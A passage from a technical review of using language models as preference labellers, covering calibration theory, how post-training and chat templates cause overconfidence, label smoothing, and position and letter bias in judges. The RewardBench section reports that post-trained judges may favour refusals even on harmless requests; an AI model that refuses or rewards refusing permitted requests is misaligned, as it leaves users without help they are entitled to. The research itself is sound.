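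Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, develop this idea into a general argument that also covers free-text answers. They group all possible answers to a question by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" are in the same class. The model's confidence c is the total probability of its most probable class. A correction multiplies the probability of every answer in that class by e^τ(c), where τ is any function of the confidence with values between −1 and 1, and then rescales all probabilities to sum to 1. With two lettered options, this adds τ(c) to the log-odds of the favoured option. The correction above has τ(0.70) = −0.44.

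A model is locally loss-optimal with respect to these corrections if none of them would lower its expected loss. The argument that pretrained models are calibrated has three steps, and only the first has a complete proof.

1. *Calibration and local loss optimality are equivalent.* Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind lowers its expected loss. The two-option case shows why. If the model is miscalibrated at some confidence, the loss has a slope there and a small shift in the right direction lowers it. If it is calibrated, the slope is zero at every level of confidence. The loss is a convex function of the log-odds, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere, so a point with zero slope is a minimum and no shift can help.

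2. *Pretraining leaves no easily learned correction unused.* This is an assumption. The reasoning is that if a simple change would have reduced the loss, training would probably have found it. An earlier theorem about neural networks supports a related claim, but doesn't establish this one for the way developers actually train language models. The assumption is fairly modest, since a model can satisfy it without being anywhere near the best possible predictor.

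3. *The corrections are easy to learn if a model can predict its own answers.* To lower the total probability of all answers that mean "Paris", a model has to adjust its first token, before it has settled on a wording. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small additional circuit could make the adjustments if it had access to the model's confidence at each point in the answer. They do not prove that training would produce such a circuit.

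The third step causes little difficulty for a labeller that answers with a letter, because its class probabilities are its next-token probabilities and it has no later wording to predict. For preference labels without written reasoning, the argument therefore depends mainly on the second step.

The argument also suggests why language models differ from the overconfident image classifier that Guo and colleagues tested. According to Nakkiran and colleagues, developers of image classifiers care most about accuracy and often keep training after the loss on unseen images starts to rise. Developers of language models watch the loss on unseen text and stop before it rises. After training, a simple correction to the confidence is therefore more likely to still help an image classifier than a language model.

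### Three predictions

Nakkiran and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on open-ended questions, since others had already studied multiple-choice ones. They ran more than 650 evaluations of pretrained and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics datasets and two datasets of factual questions. Each model saw five solved examples and answered each question 50 times, in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics questions only, after a chain of thought. The model's confidence was the share of its answers that had the most common meaning, so 35 matching answers out of 50 gave a confidence of 70%.

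The first prediction is that pretrained models will be calibrated when they answer directly, and nearly all of them were, whether they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, and calibration did not improve with accuracy. In contrast, Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were better calibrated. The difference may be because small models handle the lettered format poorly, but neither group tested this.

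The second prediction is that post-training on preferences or rewards can destroy calibration, because the first step of the argument requires a loss such as logarithmic loss. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident. The clearest comparison is between three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The pretrained version and a version fine-tuned on example answers, both trained with logarithmic loss, were better calibrated than a third version that was also trained on preferences.

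The third prediction is that a chain of thought can destroy calibration, because a model can't predict its final answer before it has worked through the problem. On mathematics questions, pretrained models were calibrated when they answered at once and underconfident when they reasoned first. The most common answer might appear in only 30 of 50 attempts, which gives a confidence of 60%, yet it was almost always correct. This is consistent with the extreme probabilities that Bai and colleagues found after a chain of thought, because they read the probability after a single chain, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues counted answers across many.

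The first of the three predictions is the strongest test of the theory. It could easily have failed, so its success across so many models is substantial evidence. The other two predictions are only that calibration can fail, so good calibration would not have contradicted the theory, and earlier researchers had already reported versions of both effects. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that their predictions are not entirely new.

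A further experiment tested the mechanism more directly. For each of five pretrained Qwen models and each of the three answer styles, the researchers trained a small add-on to immediately produce the model's own final answers to school mathematics questions, whether or not they were correct. The original model was well calibrated where the add-on could closely imitate its distribution of answers. The add-on did worst with chains of thought and with full sentences from the smallest model, and calibration was also poor in these cases. This fits the third step of the argument, but the evidence comes from 15 combinations of model and style on one dataset.

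### From quiz questions to harmlessness

The theory implies calibration only on the kind of text a model was trained to predict. Nakkiran and colleagues extend it to their test questions by assuming that pretraining data is so large and varied that a model behaves as if it had been trained on those questions. That assumption is plausible for trivia and school mathematics, but less so for lettered comparisons of two assistant responses under a written principle, which were probably very rare in the pretraining data of Anthropic's 2022 models.

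Training gives a model less incentive to be calibrated on rare kinds of question. Suppose that one in 10,000 lettered questions in the training text is a harmlessness comparison, and that on these the model gives a 70% probability to answers that are correct 60% of the time. Correcting the error would reduce the loss by 0.023 nats on each comparison, but by only about 0.000002 nats per question overall. The model would also have to learn to recognise harmlessness comparisons, because applying the same correction to every question would make it underconfident on the others. It is more likely to treat them like ordinary quiz questions. Its labels would then be calibrated only if answers given the same probability happened to be correct as often on harmlessness comparisons as on quiz questions.

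Models can be well calibrated even on questions outside the theory's scope. Nakkiran and colleagues say their theory allows for miscalibration on TruthfulQA, because the dataset concentrates on common misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues nevertheless found large models well calibrated on it when the prompt listed the answer options with letters. The theory gives conditions under which calibration should appear, so where those conditions don't hold, calibration has to be measured.

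The second obstacle is that each benchmark question has one correct answer, so a model's uncertainty reflects only its own limitations. If careful readers compared two responses to a request for medical advice, 60% might find response A less harmful and 40% might choose B. Results on these benchmarks don't show whether a model's probability would reflect that split.

The theory covers more here than the benchmarks do. If the training text contained many such comparisons and writers chose A in 60% of them, the best prediction would be 60%, whether the choices varied because the comparisons were difficult or because the writers disagreed. But that 60% would reflect only what the writers chose. Kadavath and colleagues point out that pretraining imitates people, and their analysis does not distinguish "the truth" from "what humans say".

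A third difficulty may arise because a model wrote the responses. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared pretrained models' uncertainty about each next token of their own text with their average loss on text by people. The two would be equal in a calibrated model, but the models' uncertainty increased as their text grew longer, probably because each slightly unusual token became part of the input for the next one. On encyclopedia articles and stories, large models were nearly as miscalibrated as small ones.

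A labeller that writes one letter does not accumulate errors in this way, but the two responses it reads may contain them. A model that is calibrated on text written by people may not be calibrated after reading text written by a model. Cao and colleagues did not test choices between lettered options, so the size of this effect on labels is unknown.

Some labels are therefore more trustworthy than others. If one response gives instructions for breaking into a wifi network and the other declines, the question resembles many that people have answered in writing, and most judges would agree on the answer. Benchmark evidence is reasonably relevant to such a label. It offers much less support for a label of 0.70 on two polite refusals that differ only in tone, because the pretraining text provides few examples and there may be no agreed answer.

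## Choosing between a pretrained and a post-trained labeller

Most of the evidence for calibrated choice probabilities comes from pretrained models, which is a reason to use one as the labeller. But a labeller has to apply a written principle to two responses, and a post-trained model has learned to follow instructions. The choice depends on how much post-training reduces calibration, how much skill it adds, and whether a developer can later correct the post-trained model's poorer calibration or the pretrained model's lack of skill.

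### Why training on rewards produces overconfidence

Rewards, unlike logarithmic loss, give a model no incentive to match its probabilities to the true frequencies. Take a group of two-option questions on which the model's favoured option is correct 70% of the time, and suppose that the model can't tell which of these questions it gets wrong. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. If the model chooses its favoured option with probability q, its average reward is

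0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

This increases up to q = 1, so the model gets the most reward by always choosing the favoured option. Its probability then no longer indicates how often it is right.

In practice, the penalty for drifting away from the starting model limits this effect. Let β be the weight of the penalty and p the starting model's probability for its favoured option, and assume that the starting model is calibrated. The favoured option then earns 2p − 1 more than the other on average, and the log-odds that maximise reward minus penalty are

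new log-odds = old log-odds + (2p − 1)/β

The table shows the result for β = 1/3, and what happens if a developer then applies a temperature of 2.5.

| Probability before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Probability after | Probability at T = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 2.05 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 4.60 | 0.99 | 0.86 |

In this simplified case, training on rewards multiplies the log-odds by about 2.1 to 2.5, so dividing them by a single temperature corrects most of the miscalibration.

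In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues similarly found that an assistant Anthropic had trained from one of its pretrained models, using reinforcement learning from human feedback, looked very poorly calibrated. Setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. For a choice between two options, that temperature turns a probability of 0.99 into about 0.86. Kadavath and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to reinforcement learning's tendency to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. They also cite an earlier test of gender bias, in which such assistants scored much like a pretrained model at a lower temperature.

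They call this a quick experiment and show the results only as plots. They also warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways a temperature can't correct. The formula above shows one way this could happen. Human raters reward more than correctness. If they reward refusals, for example, training adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of any option that contains a refusal. A temperature divides all log-odds by the same number, which doesn't remove this shift.

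OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) measured the model's calibration on part of the MMLU exam questions before and after post-training. The ECE rose from 0.007 to 0.074. The report gave no details of the training data or method, so these figures show the effect in one large model but not which part of post-training caused it.

### Post-training or the chat format?

Developers normally use a post-trained model through a chat template, a fixed layout that marks the user's words and the assistant's. Earlier comparisons changed both the training and the template, so either might have caused the overconfidence. To separate the two, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pretrained models and their post-trained versions on MMLU questions. They ran each post-trained version both with the chat template and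 with the pretrained model's plain prompt. They took each model's answer and confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the letters A to D.

| Model | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, post-trained with template | ECE, pretrained | ECE, post-trained, plain prompt | ECE, post-trained with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
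| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training raised the ECE of every model, by an average of 0.131 with the plain prompt. Using the chat template added another 0.027, so a developer who strips the template from a post-trained model removes about a sixth of the increase.

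The paper describes its ECE as covering all four options of each question, but the largest values fit a calculation that uses only the most probable option. For example, the post-trained Gemma 3 4B is right 58% of the time and has a reported ECE of 0.421. If it were always fully confident, its ECE would be about 0.42 when only the chosen answer counts and about 0.21 when all four options count. This suggests that the model gives its chosen answer a probability close to 100% on almost every question, which would make it a poor source of soft labels without correction.

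Post-training harms calibration much more in some models than in others, so a developer can infer little about the size of a model's calibration error from knowing that it was post-trained. In all three families, the larger post-trained model was better calibrated than the smaller one, and Llama 3.1 70B with the template was nearly as well calibrated as the pretrained Gemma 3 27B.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that a post-trained model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have written it. They gave each model a question and a proposed answer, placed the answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and asked whether it was correct. The probability of "true" was 16 percentage points higher on average when the same answer was in the assistant's turn, and the ECE was 0.098 higher. For GPT-5.2, a closed model, the difference in probability was smaller, at about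 eight points.

This is a reason to put both responses in the user's turn when labelling preferences, even if the labeller wrote them. Some of the bias might cancel in a comparison anyway, because both responses would be in the same place. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested answers one at a time, and only on factual or mathematical questions, so the size of the effect on choices between two responses is unknown.

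### Supervised fine-tuning can also harm calibration

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict the words of good example answers. This stage uses logarithmic loss, so the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues gives no reason to expect it to damage calibration.

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, report damage from supervised fine-tuning alone. They first plotted reliability diagrams on MMLU for several open models with and without instruction tuning, and the tuned versions were visibly overconfident. They then fine-tuned three pretrained models themselves, each on three collections of instructions and answers. These are the resulting ECE values on MMLU:

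| Model | Alpaca | Tülu 3 mixture | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.134 | 0.096 | 0.071 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.113 | 0.050 | 0.038 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.343 | 0.341 | 0.353 |

The error of Llama 3 8B varied by a factor of three depending on the fine-tuning data, while Gemma 2 2B was badly overconfident whichever of the three datasets it was fine-tuned on.

These results are consistent with the theory. Logarithmic loss rewards calibration on the text in the training set, and a collection of instructions and answers is much smaller and narrower than the pretraining text. A model can become calibrated on the new collection, or memorise it, while its probabilities on exam questions get worse. Huang and colleagues give a related explanation, that fine-tuning makes a model's internal features less varied, which can worsen calibration on unfamiliar data. They cite earlier evidence for the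 loss of variety and a mathematical bound for its effect on calibration. The bound limits how large the error can be, so it shows that fine-tuning could do harm, but not that it must.

Huang and colleagues use label smoothing to keep fine-tuned models calibrated. Ordinary fine-tuning sets a target probability of 1 for the next token in the example answer. Label smoothing takes away a tenth of this and spreads it evenly over the whole vocabulary, so the training loss penalizes pushing one token's probability too close to 1. With smoothing, the ECE of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on OpenHermes fell from 0.071 to 0.014, and that of Gemma 2 2B fine-tuned on the Tülu 3 mixture fell from 0.341 to 0.020. Accuracy on MMLU changed by about one percentage point at most. A developer can therefore post-train a labeller and keep it calibrated, at least on exam questions, but has to do the fine-tuning. Further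 training on preferences or rewards, which Huang and colleagues did not try, may undo the benefit.

### When confidence stops separating right from wrong

Overconfidence does limited harm if a model is still more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that post-training can also weaken this link between confidence and accuracy. The study compared the pretrained Llama 2 7B with its chat version, which Meta had trained on human feedback, on 1,000 factual questions from each of two datasets. It measured uncertainty by how much a model's 12 answers to each question varied in meaning.

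The researchers measured how well a model's uncertainty separates correct answers from wrong ones, although they call their result calibration. The score is the probability that the model was less certain about a randomly drawn wrong answer than about a randomly drawn correct one. On trivia questions, the pretrained model scored 87.5% and the chat model 79.2%. On questions that people had typed into a search engine, they scored 77.8% and 68.1%.

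Part of the gap came from wording. When Cox and colleagues spread the 12 answers over six paraphrases of the question, the chat model's scores rose to 83.6% and 73.1%, while the pretrained model's hardly changed. They also calculated how much of the variation among answers arose between paraphrases. With two paraphrases and six answers to each, this share would be about 17% if wording made no difference. On the trivia questions it was 34% for the pretrained model and 38% for the chat model, so both were sensitive to wording, the chat model somewhat more.

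This loss is more serious for labelling than overconfidence alone, because rescaling can't fix it. If a labeller gives some pairs a probability of 0.95 and others 0.90, every temperature keeps them in that order, even if the labeller is right equally often on both groups. However, the comparison covers two small models from 2023, which wrote free-text answers instead of choosing a letter.

### Which model judges better?

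RewardBench is a collection of prompts, each with two responses, one of which its makers consider better. Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO*, used it to compare six pretrained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. They showed each model one response at a time, asked a question such as whether the response was helpful and correct, and took the normalised probability of "Yes" against "No". A model judged a pair correctly if it gave the better response a higher probability of "Yes", so guessing would score 50%.

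Garg and colleagues compared pretrained and post-trained versions of six models on 23 subsets. The post-trained version did better in 104 of the 138 comparisons, worse in 27 and the same in seven, a more mixed result than their conclusion that post-trained models consistently did better. Five subsets concern harmlessness, the standard for which Constitutional AI used model labels. The table gives accuracy for the largest model in each family, with the pretrained version first.

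| Subset | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 25% → 91% | 45% → 86% | 74% → 96% |
| Offensive requests | 86% → 99% | 45% → 97% | 98% → 100% |
| XSTest, requests to refuse | 82% → 99% | 47% → 92% | 84% → 94% |
| Do-Not-Answer | 69% → 92% | 64% → 81% | 79% → 90% |
| XSTest, requests to answer | 50% → 59% | 72% → 63% | 90% → 86% |

In the first four subsets, the better response is a refusal, and all six post-trained models were more accurate than their pretrained versions, often by a wide margin. In the last subset, the request sounds harmful but isn't, and the better response answers it. On this subset, post-training improved accuracy for two of the six models, lowered it for three and left one unchanged. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore be a stronger bias towards refusals. A labeller with this bias would reward the evasive behaviour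 that Bai and colleagues were trying to eliminate.

The design also favours post-trained models. The researchers generated prompts, tried them on 50 examples per category with a post-trained Llama model, and kept the one that gave this model the highest accuracy. The prompts are instructions to answer "Yes" or "No", without the solved examples that help a pretrained model recognise its task. The safety prompts also describe every response as a refusal, though many are not.

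Several pretrained models scored far below 50%. Qwen 2.5 3B chose the better response in only 23% of the pairs with offensive requests. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so this score suggests that the model systematically favoured the worse response. It may have interpreted the question in an unintended way, and a better prompt might reverse the result. The comparison shows that pretrained models are unreliable judges when given a prompt written for assistants. It is still unknown how they would do with a suitable prompt.

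### Drawing judgement out of a pretrained model

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* that much of the ability to judge is present before post-training and takes little work to bring out. They gave the pretrained model Qwen3-4B-Base a few solved examples and had it answer open-ended requests. After each answer, the model predicted the scores from 0 to 9 that GPT-5.4 would give the answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The predictions were well above chance on three benchmarks, but they were noisy and often too high.

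The researchers then trained the model in short cycles of two phases. The first phase used reinforcement learning to reward good answers and accurate score predictions. The second showed the model its own answers with GPT-5.4's actual scores filled in and trained it only on the score tokens, so this phase did not train the answers directly. After 15 cycles and 160 different examples in total, the model's average prediction error had fallen by 0.25 to 0.66 points. Its agreement with GPT-5.4, on a measure where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.70 to 0.75 on one benchmark and from about 0.51 to 0.61 on the other two.

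Zhang and colleagues call this agreement "calibration", but the term usually applies to predicted probabilities, and their model predicts scores. The model learned to imitate GPT-5.4's scores, so it would have learned GPT-5.4's errors of judgement too. The result is useful to a developer whose pretrained model is well calibrated but judges badly, because it suggests that training on a few hundred examples might improve the model's judgement. The developer would then have to measure calibration again, because the training includes reinforcement learning.

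*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) describes an algorithm that takes unlabelled questions or comparisons and searches for a consistent set of labels. A set scores higher when a pretrained model can predict each label from all the others, and lower when it contains logical contradictions, such as labelling A as better than B and also B as better than A. The pretrained model's probabilities guide the search, but the final labels are hard, so they may not be calibrated as individual judgements.

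"Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" used its labelling method to train a reward model without human labels, and then an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both outperformed counterparts trained with human supervision. This suggests that a pretrained model can contain enough judgement to label preferences well, even when asking it about one pair at a time gives poor answers. The method fails when the desired standard is unfamiliar to the model, whereas a written principle can at least state such a standard. In one test, the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and the algorithm did no better than guessing.

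### Labellers in recent research

Recent published work mostly uses post-trained models as judges. Zhang and colleagues took all their training scores from GPT-5.4. They describe language-model judges as a standard substitute for human ratings, both in benchmarks and as a source of rewards. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026), an audit of models that grade text on a numerical scale, tested seven judges, all post-trained. Four were open models, among them Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120B, and three were closed OpenAI models, which the researchers included to reflect real evaluation pipelines.

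Neither project used the probability of a choice as a label. The judges in the audit ran at a temperature of 0, so they always gave the most probable rating, and Zhang and colleagues used whole-number scores from GPT-5.4. Judges used in this way do not need calibrated token probabilities, so the main reason for choosing a pretrained model does not apply.

Companies generally sell access to their strongest models only in post-trained form, so outside developers who want a pretrained labeller have to choose among open models. The companies themselves have both versions, but these research projects don't show which one a company uses to label data for its own assistants, or whether it keeps the probabilities.

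### Errors that a temperature can and cannot correct

The evidence suggests giving more weight to a labeller's judgement than to uniform overconfidence, because a developer can correct the overconfidence afterwards but cannot supply missing judgement by adjusting the probabilities. Three hypothetical labellers illustrate this on a set of pairs, half of them obvious and half subtle. The first is pretrained and calibrated. The second is post-trained and more accurate, but its log-odds are 2.5 times too large. The third is as accurate as the second, but gives every choice it makes a probability of 97%.

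| Labeller | Correct on obvious pairs | Correct on subtle pairs | Stated probabilities | Brier score | Brier score at best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, calibrated | 90% | 54% | 90% and 54% | 0.169 | 0.169 |
| Post-trained, uniformly overconfident | 95% | 60% | 99.9% and 73% | 0.154 | 0.144 |
| Post-trained, equally confident everywhere | 95% | 60% | 97% and 97% | 0.212 | 0.174 |

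The uniformly overconfident labeller has the best Brier score even before correction, and a temperature of 2.5 also calibrates it. Adjusting the temperature doesn't improve the pretrained labeller. Its probabilities on the subtle pairs can be close to 50% and still be calibrated, because it is almost guessing, but those labels will contain little information.

The third labeller is more accurate than the pretrained one, which is right 72% of the time, but it has a worse Brier score even after temperature scaling. The best temperature changes each of its 97% probabilities to 77.5%, its overall accuracy. This brings its ECE to zero, but its probabilities are still too low for obvious pairs and too high for subtle ones.

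A developer should therefore fit a temperature to each candidate model, then compare the models against human judgements on a separate, shared set of pairs. If the post-trained model has the lower Brier score after this correction, its original overconfidence is no reason to reject it. Without human judgements, the developer cannot fit a temperature, and a post-trained model's raw probabilities are risky as soft labels. A pretrained model is then safer, but only for comparisons it can judge, and finding out which those are also takes some human judgements.

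## Writing the question and reading off the probability

A labeller can give different probabilities for the same two responses if a developer rephrases the question, changes the solved examples or swaps the order of the responses. These changes don't affect which response is better, so the developer has to keep their effects on the probability small, or measure them and remove them from the label.

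### The principle and the solved examples

More detailed instructions do not reliably improve the labels. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale et al., 2024) compared a short instruction, which essentially asked which response was better, with a long one that resembled the guidelines for human raters. The labeller was the largest of three sizes of PaLM 2, a Google model post-trained to follow instructions. The table shows how often its choices matched people's.

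| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction, no examples | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short instruction, two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Long instruction, no examples | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Long instruction, two examples | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Long instruction, eight examples | 69.8% | – | – |

Each figure is based on 3,000 to 4,000 comparisons, so differences of less than a point may be due to chance. Solved examples helped with harmlessness but not with the other two tasks, and including eight lowered accuracy on summaries by 7.6 points. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model may already have understood those tasks, so the examples only distracted it. Pretrained labellers probably need examples more, because they rely on them to recognise the task.

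The answers in the examples can bias the label. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3, a pretrained model, classify short texts as positive or negative in *Calibrate Before Use*. It was biased towards answers that were frequent among the examples or came near the end. After three positive examples and then a negative one, the version with 2.7 billion parameters labelled nearly 90% of the texts negative, although the test set was balanced. Changing only the order of four examples could move its accuracy from 54% to 93%.

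For preference labels, (A) should be the right answer in half of the examples and (B) in the other half. The last example will still favour one letter, so the examples should be shuffled for each comparison to keep it from always being the same one, although this adds some noise to individual labels.

Zhao and colleagues also estimated a prompt's bias without knowing any correct answers. They replaced the text with "N/A", which should get 50% for each answer. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%, or log-odds of 0.48. Subtracting 0.48 from the log-odds of every other text removes this bias, so a text that had received 70% now gets 59%. They call the method calibration but distinguish it from statistical calibration, because it only resets the model's neutral point.

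A developer could do the same for a labeller by using identical text for both responses. However, the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) reports that such corrections can be unreliable when the input has several sentences, as a comparison of two long responses does.

### The tokens and the leftover probability

The developer also has to choose which tokens to score. Many models have separate tokens for "A" and for "A" with a space in front. If the prompt ends with "The answer is:", the model may also write an opening bracket before the letter. Scoring the wrong tokens gives the probabilities of two continuations that the model would hardly ever write.

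Normalisation hides this mistake. Probabilities of 0.72 and 0.08 for the two letters give a label of 0.90, and so do probabilities of 0.0072 and 0.0008. Other tokens have 20% of the probability in the first case and 99.2% in the second. The label doesn't record this leftover probability, so the developer has to store it separately.

Some of the leftover probability may belong to other ways of writing the same answer. Lettered options have fewer such variants than written-out answers, but a model can still write "Response A" or a lower-case "a". *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how these variants compete for probability.

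Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) show in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that this competition cannot have changed the model's choice if the leftover probability is smaller than the gap between the two most probable options. If A has 0.72 and the next option has 0.08, the gap is 0.64 and the leftover is 0.20, so the competition cannot have changed the choice of A.

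Leftover probability affects a soft label more than it affects a choice. The correct label would be 0.72 if the whole 0.20 consisted of other ways to answer B, and 0.92 if it consisted of other ways to answer A. In the wifi example, the leftover was 0.029, so the label had to be between 0.67 and 0.70.

Showing the options in the prompt and adding solved examples reduces the leftover probability, which is the probability the model puts on anything other than the options. With instruction-tuned models and two examples, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that this leftover could have affected the choice in at most 5% of questions on any of three datasets. But a small leftover doesn't guarantee good answers. For two pretrained models, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, showing the options increased the probability on them but substantially reduced accuracy.

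A large leftover probability often means that the model was about to do something other than choose, such as start an explanation. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) studied what happens when a developer reads off a choice anyway. They showed pairs of responses, in both orders, to five post-trained models with at most 8 billion parameters, and told the models to answer with exactly one character. They checked whether the most probable first token was one of the two permitted answers in both orders.

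How often a model was ready to answer depended heavily on the option labels, the data and the prompt. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult technical comparisons, Qwen3-8B was ready to answer for 51% of pairs when the options were X and Y, 66% when they were A and B, and 68% when they were 1 and 2. On LLMBar, a set of shorter comparisons about following instructions, it was ready for every pair. Llama 3.1 8B was ready for 99.8% of JudgeBench pairs, whereas an earlier study with a different prompt reported 9.5% for the same model. A developer therefore has to measure this rate for the exact model, prompt and data.

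For the 924 pairs that failed the check, choosing the more probable of the two permitted tokens gave a different preferred response in 89.7% of cases when the order of the responses was swapped. When the models wrote out an answer first, the preference changed in 47.5% of cases. In 827 of the 829 reversals under the forced choice between tokens, the model had chosen whichever response came first. All of these pairs came from the three Qwen3 models. The other two models almost always began with a permitted answer, which left too few pairs to analyse, so the finding may not apply to other model families.

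Forcing a choice changed accuracy by less than a percentage point in seven of ten conditions, since the models were close to guessing on these pairs with or without it. Villuri and colleagues conclude that forcing a choice mainly misleads people who measure a judge's position bias. It could affect soft labels more than accuracy, because a soft label depends on how much more probable one token is than the other, while accuracy depends only on which is more probable. Software that blocks every token except the permitted answers has the same effect as normalisation, and developers who use it should first record the probabilities without blocking.

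### Position bias and letter bias

A labeller may favour whichever option comes first or last, which is position bias, or it may favour a particular letter wherever it appears. The two are hard to tell apart in an ordinary comparison because (A) always comes first. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some models avoided option D, but moving the correct answers around could not show whether they were avoiding the letter or the last position.

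*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) separated the two biases in tests of 20 models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. One of them, the pretrained model LLaMA-30B, chose A for 34.6% of questions and D for 15.8%, although each letter was correct equally often. Its accuracy on MMLU rose from 53% to 68% when the correct answer was always A, and fell to 41% when it was always D.

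To find the cause, the researchers first shuffled the letters, so that B, for instance, could label any position. They then removed the letters and had the models choose among the option texts. They measured bias as the standard deviation of accuracy across the letters or positions of the correct answer. For gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU, this was 5.5 percentage points in the normal format, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters, so most of this model's bias came from the letters.

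Removing the letters also reduced the bias of most other models, but the remaining bias varied irregularly between models and tasks. Removing them usually reduced accuracy too, so Zheng and colleagues advise against it. Telling gpt-3.5-turbo that the options were in random order and to consider them without bias did not help. Neither did using other symbols, such as lower-case letters or numbers. Solved examples can change the direction of the bias. LLaMA-30B chose C too rarely without examples and too often after five.

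These were exam questions. For preference labels, Lee and colleagues showed their three labellers each pair of summaries in both orders and counted how often each labeller favoured the same position both times.

| Labeller | Same position both times | Position it then favoured | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L (largest) | 18% | first, in 94% of cases | 78.0% |
| PaLM 2 S | 21% | second, in 91% of cases | 73.8% |
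| PaLM 2 XS (smallest) | 56% | second, in 99% of cases | 62.7% |

A labeller that guessed at random would favour the same position in half of all pairs, so the 56% alone could be noise, but the 99% shows that it is bias. All three labellers wrote out their reasoning before choosing, so the figures may differ for labels without reasoning. The test also included only pairs that the human raters had been confident about. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that position bias is strongest when the two responses are close in quality, so the bias may be worse in ordinary training data.

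Position bias persists in newer models. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested three of them on SummEval, a dataset of summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict with the order of the summaries on 908 pairs, and on 794 of these it chose the second summary both times. GPT-4o-mini had a moderate bias towards the second position, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost none. In tests by Villuri and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B reversed its choice on 58% of JudgeBench pairs even though it nearly always began with a permitted answer, so a small leftover doesn't rule out position bias.

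### Asking in both orders

Lee and colleagues ask about every pair twice, swapping the responses the second time, and average the two probabilities for each response. Swapping changes both a response's position and its letter, so averaging counteracts position bias and letter bias without having to separate them.

Suppose a response gets a probability of 0.80 when it comes first and 0.50 when it comes second. The average is 0.65. A developer could also average the log-odds, which are 1.386 and 0. Their mean is 0.693, which corresponds to a probability of 0.667.

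The second calculation is exactly right if coming first adds a constant b to a response's log-odds and coming second subtracts it. Let L be the log-odds that the response would have without any bias:

L + b = 1.386

L − b = 0

Adding the equations eliminates b and gives L = 0.693. The bias b is also 0.693, so coming first doubles the odds. The bias may differ from pair to pair, as long as it is the same in both orders of each pair.

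Zheng and colleagues make essentially this assumption. They treat the observed probability of an option as proportional to the model's bias toward the letter times the probability it would give the content without that bias. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The assumption also suits the preference model later trained on the labels, because Bradley-Terry models can include an effect of order within each pair, as *DIAL* (2026) notes, citing work from 1977.

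Position could instead act through a blend, where the labeller's probability puts 30% of the weight on whichever response comes first and 70% on its unbiased judgement. If that judgement gives a response a probability of 0.714, the labeller's probability is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.714 = 0.80 when the response comes first and 0.70 × 0.714 = 0.50 when it comes second. These are the same two numbers as before, but the right label is now 0.714, and neither average produces it. Averaging probabilities is exact only if position adds a fixed amount to the probability itself, which can't be true in general because adding 0.15 to 0.95 would give more than 1.

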